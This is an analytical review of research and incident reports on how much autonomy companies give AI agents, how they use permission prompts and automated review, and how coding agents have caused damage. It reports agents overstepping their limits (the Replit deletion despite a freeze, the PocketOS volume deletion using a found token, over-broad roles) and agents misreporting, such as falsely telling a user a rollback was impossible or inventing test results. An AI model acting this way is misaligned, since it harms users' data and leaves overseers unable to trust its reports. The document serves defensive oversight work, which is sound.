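Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two kinds of data. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (individual requests to use a tool) from the service other companies use to build agents on Claude. Anthropic used a Claude model to judge, from each call and its context, whether the agent had safeguards, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the action. The second is Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish.

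In the sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73%, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

The 73% could be wrong in either direction. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, it might count a customer's message that the agent was only moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. But it can't see what its customers do outside the service. If the kitchenware retailer's own software holds each refund until an employee approves it, the call may look unsupervised to Anthropic. The label also doesn't show whether a safeguard works.

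The 0.8% average for irreversible calls is a poor estimate for a refund agent, because nearly half of the calls are for software engineering, and developers can undo most edits to code. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent does on almost every ticket. If a ticket takes twelve calls, including one that sends an email and one that issues a refund, a sixth of the agent's calls are irreversible, about twenty times the average.

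Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. Suppose 100 coding tasks take 500 calls each and 100 refund tickets take five each. The coding tasks are half of the jobs but make up 99% of the calls.

People also seemed less involved in difficult work. Claude found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones. This may be because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and because experienced users, who tend to allow more autonomy, may also bring harder tasks.

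Newer data cover more office work. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.2 million sessions with Cowork, its agent for general work, in May 2026. About half of the use was business operations and text-based work, and a small share was software development. These shares don't show how closely people supervised the tasks.

### Why automatic approval and interruptions both rise

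When Anthropic did the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops.)

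People who trust the agent more also stop it more often. This can happen because they no longer approve each edit in advance. Suppose the agent starts to edit the wrong file. A new user who approves each edit sees the file name in the prompt and clicks "no", without having to interrupt the agent. An experienced user who has switched the prompts off sees the agent working on the wrong file and has to interrupt it.

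Anthropic plausibly interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent, but many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. In a large sample of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

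The comparison also doesn't prove that experience makes people more comfortable with automatic approval. It includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its findings in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

Stanford researchers have since analysed independently collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions, which open-source developers had agreed to publish (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-chat*). Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time. In 45.7% of turns, they let the agent finish and then objected to the result. Objecting afterwards works well for code that nobody has released yet, but it is too late when an agent has already issued a refund.

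Baumann and colleagues also got a different result from Anthropic on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In the Stanford data, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The users and periods differ, so both results could be right. Still, the retailer shouldn't count on its agent to stop and ask when it encounters an expired card.

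### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, many companies restrict agents more than they need to.

The median turn in Claude Code stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually making more use of abilities the models already had. From mid-January it declined somewhat, while the number of users was doubling.

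The pattern looks less smooth in Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which analyses Claude Code data from client companies in spring 2026. When Claude Opus 4.7 came out, its 99.9th-percentile run time rose above 150 minutes and then settled near 90. The previous model's had stayed between 70 and 100 minutes. A new model can therefore change how long people let agents run, at least for a while.

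| Source | Median turn | 99.9th percentile | Whose turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at its peak | All interactive Claude Code users |
| Baumann and colleagues | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes | Open-source developers who share their logs |
| Jellyfish Research | 1 minute | 94 minutes, including idle time | Employees of client companies |

Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. Jellyfish found that some agents ran for hours because they were waiting for automated tests or checking something every ten minutes. It also reported that 83% of the longest turns had little human supervision, but this is almost true by definition, because a turn ends when a person steps in.

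A second piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But better agents need less help, so we would expect this change even if people were already giving the agent as much autonomy as it could handle.

Anthropic also compares its data with tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent ran.

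A 50% success rate is also too low for most business tasks. If agents have the kind of half-life Ord proposed, an agent that completes half of all five-hour tasks reaches 90% reliability only on tasks of about 45 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about four minutes. Much of the apparent overhang could disappear when measured at the success rate a company needs.

An agent can also finish a task but do something nobody wanted along the way. In 41% of the Stanford sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. This code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. An automated scanner counted the vulnerabilities, and agents may have written more of the code in projects where security mattered less, so autonomy may not explain the whole difference. But the figures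 are no evidence that users are too cautious. Users are also becoming less cautious. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

OpenAI's data allow a better test because they cover different groups of people using the same agent. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined the use of Codex inside OpenAI and at other organisations in June 2026.

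Within one week, 28.6% of the OpenAI employees who used Codex had at least five agents working at once. At other organisations, 67.4% of users never had two working at once. The median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June, and the heaviest 1% of users reached about 71 hours a day by running several agents in parallel. Running times at other organisations were much shorter.

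Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, usage would look similar wherever the same model is available. The gap between OpenAI and other companies is good evidence that the others could use agents more than they do. But OpenAI's employees know the models unusually well, have no usage limits and often do work that suits the models. Permissions and security requirements may hold other companies back, but the study doesn't measure their effect, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from concerns about safety. Running times also don't show how often people checked the work or whether it was correct. OpenAI, which sells Codex, employed or paid all the researchers.

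Individual users have been delegating larger tasks too. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a sample of users in which 25.6% had given Codex at least one task that a model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Johnston and colleagues report that this share had grown almost tenfold since the start of the year. The sample included only people who allowed OpenAI to train on their queries.

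There is a fairly strong case that companies could delegate more work to agents, but a much weaker one that they could do so without more harm, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI compared how often things went wrong on similar tasks with more and less autonomy. Where one mistake could cost $20,000, a company may have good reason to delegate less than an agent could do.

### What people do with permission prompts

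In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its March report. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands if one in 200 were harmful. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of carelessness, since most of them approved a clearly dangerous command. Users rejected 39% of plans, thirteen times the rate for single commands, but this difference doesn't measure how much more alert they were, since a developer may reject a safe plan because another approach would be better.

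Many people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Some of these rules allow every shell command. Many more allow any code written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because a Python script can delete files or send data to an outsider. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with "python".

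Users probably turn off approval prompts because each one interrupts their work, and Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later analysis by Anthropic. A company whose policy requires employees to approve every action may find that a quarter of sessions involve no approval. Checking employees' settings is an easy way to find out, and administrators can set a default for the whole company.

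Some software also offers to stop asking about a type of command, so a user who accepts out of fatigue gives the agent a standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems allow for the possibility that users approve repeatedly out of fatigue, not preference. It also recommends letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. For example, a manager who refuses one bank transfer may want the agent to try another account, or may want it never to use bank transfers.

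Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with automated review than with manual approval. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the automated reviewer in Cursor, a coding tool, blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

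These figures measure convenience, not how many harmful actions got through.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic tried to measure this in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

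Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each cause serious harm. The safety systems flag all 63, plus enough harmless sessions to bring the total to 1,000 with manual approval and 2,625 with automated review. The harm rates among flagged sessions are then 6.3% and 2.4%, the same as Anthropic reported. This could happen if sessions with automated review run longer and give the systems more chances to flag something minor. The bias could also go the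 other way, so that the reported rates understate automated review's advantage. Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions in each mode or the share that its systems flagged.

Users may also choose their mode according to the risk. If they follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manual sessions will include more work on live databases, where a mistake can easily score 7. Automated review would then look safer even if it caught no more mistakes than people do.

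"Manual approval" may not always mean that a person looked at the action, either. Rules that allow every Python command let those commands run without a prompt in manual mode, but automated review ignores such rules. Some of the harm in manual sessions could come from actions that nobody reviewed. That would still be a reason to use automated review, but it wouldn't show that a model reviews requests better than a person who reads them.

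The comparison is therefore consistent with automated review being safer but can't establish it. Randomly assigning users to a mode would give much stronger evidence. Anthropic could also learn something by comparing harm across all sessions on the affected accounts before and after it changed the default in August 2026. After the change, fewer of the people using automated review would have chosen it themselves, though other changes at the same time could still affect the result.

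Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted automated review, its users submit about 25% more code changes. Automated review may well help, but this comparison has the same problem, because people who were already more productive with agents may also have been more eager to try it.

### Tired reviewers or better code

Companies often rely on an employee to review an agent's finished work, especially its code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers become less demanding with experience. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in public projects between January and July 2025. A reviewer can approve a change, request corrections or simply comment.

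Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second gives a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%, because it averages over the gradual change. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest.

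Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. The median time between a change being submitted and reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, possibly because work was piling up. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this pattern better than a justified increase in trust does.

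They did rule out some other explanations. The typical change didn't get smaller, and reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, because approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. In June, the approval rate for agents' changes was about ten percentage points higher than for people's.

However, better code could also explain these findings. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the code's quality. Better agents would raise approval of agents' code without affecting approval of people's code. The drop in comments also fits this explanation, since reviewers have less to say about code with fewer faults. Project teams may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

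Yu and colleagues' strongest reply is that, in a statistical model that included both each reviewer's experience and the date, approval rose with experience and hardly at all with the date. If better agents were the cause, the date should matter more. But a reviewer's experience always increases over time, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are difficult to separate. Approval would also rise with experience if a team learned to use agents well.

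Both explanations are probably partly right, and the data can't show how much each contributes. Fatigue is a risk, because Anthropic's testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and better code couldn't explain that drop. But those testers answered dozens of prompts in one sitting, while the code reviewers worked over weeks or months. Even the most experienced reviewers left more than half of their reviews without an approval, so they weren't approving everything automatically.

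A company will face the same question in its own pilot. Suppose the retailer's staff reject 5% of the address changes an agent proposes in the first month and 1% in the third. The agent may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking. To find out, a second employee could recheck 200 randomly chosen approvals from each of those months, without knowing which month each came from. If the employee found two mistakes in the first month's sample and eight in the third's, the staff were probably missing more mistakes, and the low rejection rate would not be a good reason to drop the approval step.

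## Reported incidents of unintended actions

Anthropic's figures on flagged sessions compare how often serious harm occurred but include almost no detail about how it happened. Published incident reports often describe a failure in detail, including the command that caused it, so a reader can work out what access the agent had and which check would have stopped it. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several incidents from AI laboratories' own tests, but the cases here come from people using agents for ordinary work.

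### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, software investor and SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build a web app for a database of business contacts. He was partway through what NDTV describes as a twelve-day experiment with the agent. The app and the database both ran on Replit's own platform, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told it to always show him proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted the live database anyway. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies were lost.

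Both instructions were only text in the model's input, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from production, which means the workspace for testing changes was connected to the real records. Separating the two would have blocked the deletion whether or not the model followed the freeze.

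The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin later wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY that the rollback had worked, and Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, states that a rollback includes database changes. The loss was temporary, but a user who believed the agent might not have tried to restore the data.

Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's statement that it had "panicked". That statement is weak evidence of why it acted as it did, because the agent wrote it afterwards, when Lemkin asked for an explanation.

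Masad called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit began automatically separating development and production databases over the weekend. Fortune (2025) adds that the company improved rollbacks and was developing a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. These changes, which don't depend on the model following instructions better, mostly limit what the agent can reach and make damage easier to undo.

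Lemkin was in effect running a pilot with a time limit but no limit on the agent's access, so he risked the same loss as in a full deployment. He could have tested most of the app in a sandbox.

### Kiro and the thirteen-hour outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let its coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent's task was to fix a bug, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a public incident database. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that service was interrupted for 13 hours, according to GeekWire.

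The agent was working with an engineer's permissions. AWS told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". (A role is a named set of permissions in a cloud system.)

In the same statement, AWS said that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervention. It is unclear from these statements which check was missing, because somebody could have either switched off the authorisation requests or approved the deletion.

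The accounts also conflict over whether AWS required a second person to approve the change. Wang and colleagues write that the engineer's permissions let Kiro bypass a two-person sign-off that AWS normally required. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that peer review became mandatory only after the outage. In its public reply, Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added, which fits The Decoder's version better. Both accounts could be partly right if AWS already required sign-off for only some changes.

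Amazon said in its reply that the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. The reply doesn't describe how engineers restored the service.

### Was the agent or its access at fault?

Amazon attributes the outage to user error. It argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool, or without one. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

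Amazon is right that a role with narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, whether a person or an AI agent was using it. But the role only made the deletion possible, and if the Financial Times's sources are right, the agent chose to carry it out.

If an engineer with this role wrongly deleted a live system once in 100,000 tasks and an agent did so once in 5,000, giving the agent the same role would multiply the expected loss by twenty. These rates are hypothetical, and the agent's real rate could be lower than the engineer's. But AI's involvement is a coincidence only if the two rates are about the same, and Amazon offered no evidence that they are.

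Nobody outside Amazon can check the details. AWS had an internal report on the cause but didn't publish it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Financial Times's sources are anonymous, and Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions. Whichever explanation is right, a company can guard against a similar outage by giving the agent its own, narrower role and requiring a second person's approval before it deletes anything live.

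Amazon also disputed the claim that a second event had affected AWS, calling it "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in another part of Amazon.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and again blamed user error. It noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. However, Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was deleted before a meeting.

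### PocketOS and the forgotten key

A 2026 case is better documented because both the customer, PocketOS, and its cloud provider published accounts. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing), according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

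The agent found an access token, a kind of secret key, on Crane's machine. It used the token to tell Railway, the cloud provider, to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The Daily WTF quotes his complaint that nothing warned him it could also delete data, but criticises him for where he stored it. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had the broadest of Railway's four access levels, which covered everything in the account. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose.

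Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, which gave people time to cancel a mistaken one. The agent sent its request through Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately.

The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Deleting the volume also removed the backups from the customer's view, so they seemed to be gone too. However, Railway kept separate copies for disasters and recovered all the data. Wang and colleagues cite the deleted backups as an example of an agent destroying what was needed to undo its own action, which makes the loss sound more permanent than it was.

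Abdelwahab thinks the agent saw the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. That would make the deletion an honest mistake, an overeager action or both. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's explanation of what went wrong. The agent's reasons are uncertain, but Railway confirmed the main facts about the token's access and the deletion.

Asking Crane to approve the command might not have helped much. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so he could have seen that it would delete something but not whether that was test data or customers' records.

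Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, however the request arrives. This safeguard causes unusually little disruption. The provider stores unwanted data for two extra days, but the agent doesn't have to wait and nobody has to read a prompt. A retailer could do the same for deleted customer records.

### Near misses at Anthropic

In its August 2026 article on auto mode, Anthropic describes three actions that automated review stopped during its own staff's work.

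During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs running on a shared computing cluster. It also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of chips that were training AI models. A reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

In another case, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. The reviewer compared the request with the permissions the role would grant and caught the mismatch. Creating the role might not have caused any visible damage immediately, but it would have granted the kind of excessive access that allowed a poor decision to cause an outage at AWS and PocketOS.

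In the third case, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

Limiting the agent's access could also have prevented some of the harm, but perhaps less easily. An engineer who manages a large cluster may sometimes need an agent that can stop many processes, so it helps to check whether the current task requires stopping that many.

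Agents completed other unintended actions before Anthropic introduced automated review. An earlier Anthropic article mentions an agent that deleted branches of shared code after misinterpreting an instruction, and one that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic chose the three near misses for an article promoting auto mode, so they illustrate how review can work but not how often it does.

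### Twelve ways for an interaction to fail

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns across 695 incidents. They started with two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for an "agentic" tag and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates, which they checked against news reports and other sources. They excluded 255 because the system wasn't an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure didn't arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

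A random sample of 280 records that the search had left out included 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones in the two databases. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the missed incidents affect the counts more than the list of failure types.

The study uses a broad definition of an agent that includes companion chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot. It classifies 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning the user was involved in each thing the system did, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or observed. Many of the low-autonomy systems were chatbots that could write harmful text but couldn't take actions such as deleting a database.

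The researchers identified twelve kinds of failure. One incident can appear in several rows.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or who checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing or will do next | 19 | 19 |
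| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent does more, or reaches further, than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it affects later work or other people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the problem too late to prevent its effects | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
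| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or properly correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Behavioural drift | The agent gradually departs from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | Access for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People rely too much on the system | 49 | 5 |

Boundary violations were the most common type of reported incident. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the agent had been able to search but not pay, it would have returned a list of options instead.

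In incidents where people had no time to intervene, the agent usually had high autonomy. For example, someone got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records by wording the request as routine administration. The export did not need human approval, and the log recorded it only after the data had left.

Even when there is time, stopping an agent can be hard. A director at Meta watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and couldn't use her phone to stop it. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. A company should therefore test the off switch before a pilot, including from wherever the person on call is likely to be.

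Agents can also harm people who have never used them. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. The user lost nothing, so asking users to approve risky actions may not protect other people.

### What changes with autonomy

All twelve kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, but their consequences differed. In one failed repair at low autonomy, Microsoft Copilot repeated false accusations about a journalist three days after the company had removed them. In another at high autonomy, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. False text can be very damaging, but a company can in principle correct it, whereas most of the deleted files could not be recovered.

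Wang and colleagues found every category of failure at both levels of autonomy, and they conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes which form of failure occurs but not whether one occurs. The evidence shows that low autonomy doesn't rule out any category, but it doesn't show that failures are just as likely, and low autonomy could still make them much rarer. The categories are also broad, which makes each one easier to find at both levels. "Boundary violation", for example, includes both an altered headshot and an unwanted purchase. The researchers themselves call the overlap a property of their classification and not a claim about agents.

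The paper acknowledges another weakness in the comparison. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so differences between the groups may partly reflect newer products or changes in what journalists cover.

The advice to look beyond the autonomy setting is still sound, because an agent's access varies separately from that setting. A company choosing a pilot can judge it better by whether staff can see, stop and undo the agent's actions than by the product's label.

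### Damaged files and unhelpful prompts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. Most (205) came from GitHub, where users report faults to developers, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without any demonstrated damage.

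In the reports of harm or attacks, agents overwrote files (44%), deleted them (39%), or leaked secrets (the rest). The damage extended beyond the project the agent was working on in 42% of cases. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's entire home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

Among the reports that made clear whether the damage was recoverable, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took considerable effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. The true share of easy repairs is probably higher, because people have little reason to report damage they can fix quickly.

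Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases where the timing was known, but in 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it made false claims, such as inventing test results or recovery steps. Lemkin's experience with the rollback was therefore not unique, and a company should check its backups directly instead of asking the agent whether they work.

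Zhong and colleagues traced the causes to the model in 168 reports, to weaknesses in the surrounding software in 218 and to users' review of actions in 105. Many reports involved more than one cause. The model ignored or lost track of explicit instructions in 56 reports. In half of those, the software had removed the instruction from the model's working text while shortening a long session, so a freeze can stop working without anyone cancelling it.

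Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 reports. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give users enough information to decide. For example, one user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and the prompt showed a dense script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about the editing command. Short prompts can be hard to judge too, because approving a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that file contains.

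These reports support the finding from Hossain and colleagues' experiment that people need to see what an action will do as well as the action itself. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts lead users to approve everything.

Their solution is a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can reverse a leak. In tests, agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the user could still reject the harmful changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The user still has to notice a bad change in the final review, but the original file still exists at that point.

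### Rates and typical severity

Incident reports can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 file reports and Codex for 61, but Claude Code isn't necessarily more dangerous. It may have had more users, or users who were more likely to report problems. Similarly, if incidents doubled in a year while companies used agents ten times as much, the rate of incidents would have fallen.

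Published incidents are also a poor guide to typical severity. Suppose agents cause 1,000 mishaps, of which ten are serious. If journalists cover half of the serious ones and one in 200 of the minor ones, they publish about five of each. About half of the published incidents are serious, compared with 1% of all mishaps.

Some incidents may go unreported because companies have good reasons to keep embarrassing failures to themselves. The Kiro outage attracted attention because employees spoke to a newspaper. According to The Stack, AWS publishes only about one full postmortem a year. Surveys can ask companies about mishaps they never announced, but the answers depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit.

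A company can get a more useful rate by recreating known incidents in a sandbox. The retailer could leave a spare administrator key where its refund agent will find it, make an ordinary refund fail, and repeat this 300 times with different tickets. If the agent uses the key in six runs, the estimated rate for that situation is 2%, which gives the retailer a good reason to find every real key before the pilot begins. If the agent never uses the key, the rate in similar situations is probably below 1%. At 600 tickets a day, that could still mean several attempts a day if such keys are common.

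## Interviews with firms that run agents

Interviewers can ask why a company gave its agent so much access, which incident reports rarely explain. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and 6 in late-stage pilots. They also ran an online survey, whose main results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use. They collected the data between April and November 2025.

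Most of these agents had little autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent followed a workflow that developers had laid out in advance. For example, one AI agent used in health insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each part but can't change the order.

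Short runs limit how far errors can compound, but the 68% reflects more than caution. Teams also limited steps because each one adds delay and some problems don't need many.

Prototypes and research systems ran for more steps than deployed ones. Pan and colleagues think teams experiment freely and then tighten the limits before deployment, but the more autonomous systems may instead never reach deployment. The survey recorded each system only once, so it can't show which explanation is right.

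The companies also chose work in which a delay does little harm. Two thirds of the deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 case-study agents could work in the background. Teams reported that an agent taking five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague.

### The limits that teams chose

Six of the 20 teams kept their agents read-only. One of these agents investigates faults for site reliability engineers, who keep online services running. It writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer carries out the repair. With this limit, Amazon's Kiro could have recommended deleting the live environment but couldn't have done it. The company still saves time on diagnosis, which may be most of the work, but little on the repair.

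Three teams let agents make changes only in a sandbox or simulated environment. One of these agents rewrites programs to run on a different version of Spark, a data-processing system. It tests its changes in a copy of the live environment, and the company merges them only after software checks pass. It had the most autonomy of the 20 agents, as the only one that could explore freely without a predefined workflow, but it also had some of the tightest limits on its access. The arrangement works because software can test code, so it wouldn't help the kitchenware retailer find out whether a lid was really cracked.

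Another team, whose agent also diagnoses faults, built its own interface between the agent and the production tools. The agent can use only the operations the interface offers and can't see how the systems behind it work. The interface is similar to the typed actions that Sohail and Haider tested, and somebody has to maintain it too.

One company's agent helps its cloud engineers and business staff. It gets the same permissions as whoever is using it, so in principle an employee can't use it to open a document that she couldn't open herself. The team admitted that this is hard to enforce, because agents can get around the limits when tools and documents have conflicting permissions. Suppose Maya can't open the payroll file, but she can use a search tool that has indexed it. An agent working for her might then quote her colleagues' salaries.

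Several teams released their agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and an expert is usually nearby. In the survey, 52% of deployed systems mainly served employees and 40% served outside customers. In the case studies, however, 15 of the 20 systems served other businesses, so these limits also apply to agents used outside the company.

### Why so few developers rank compliance first

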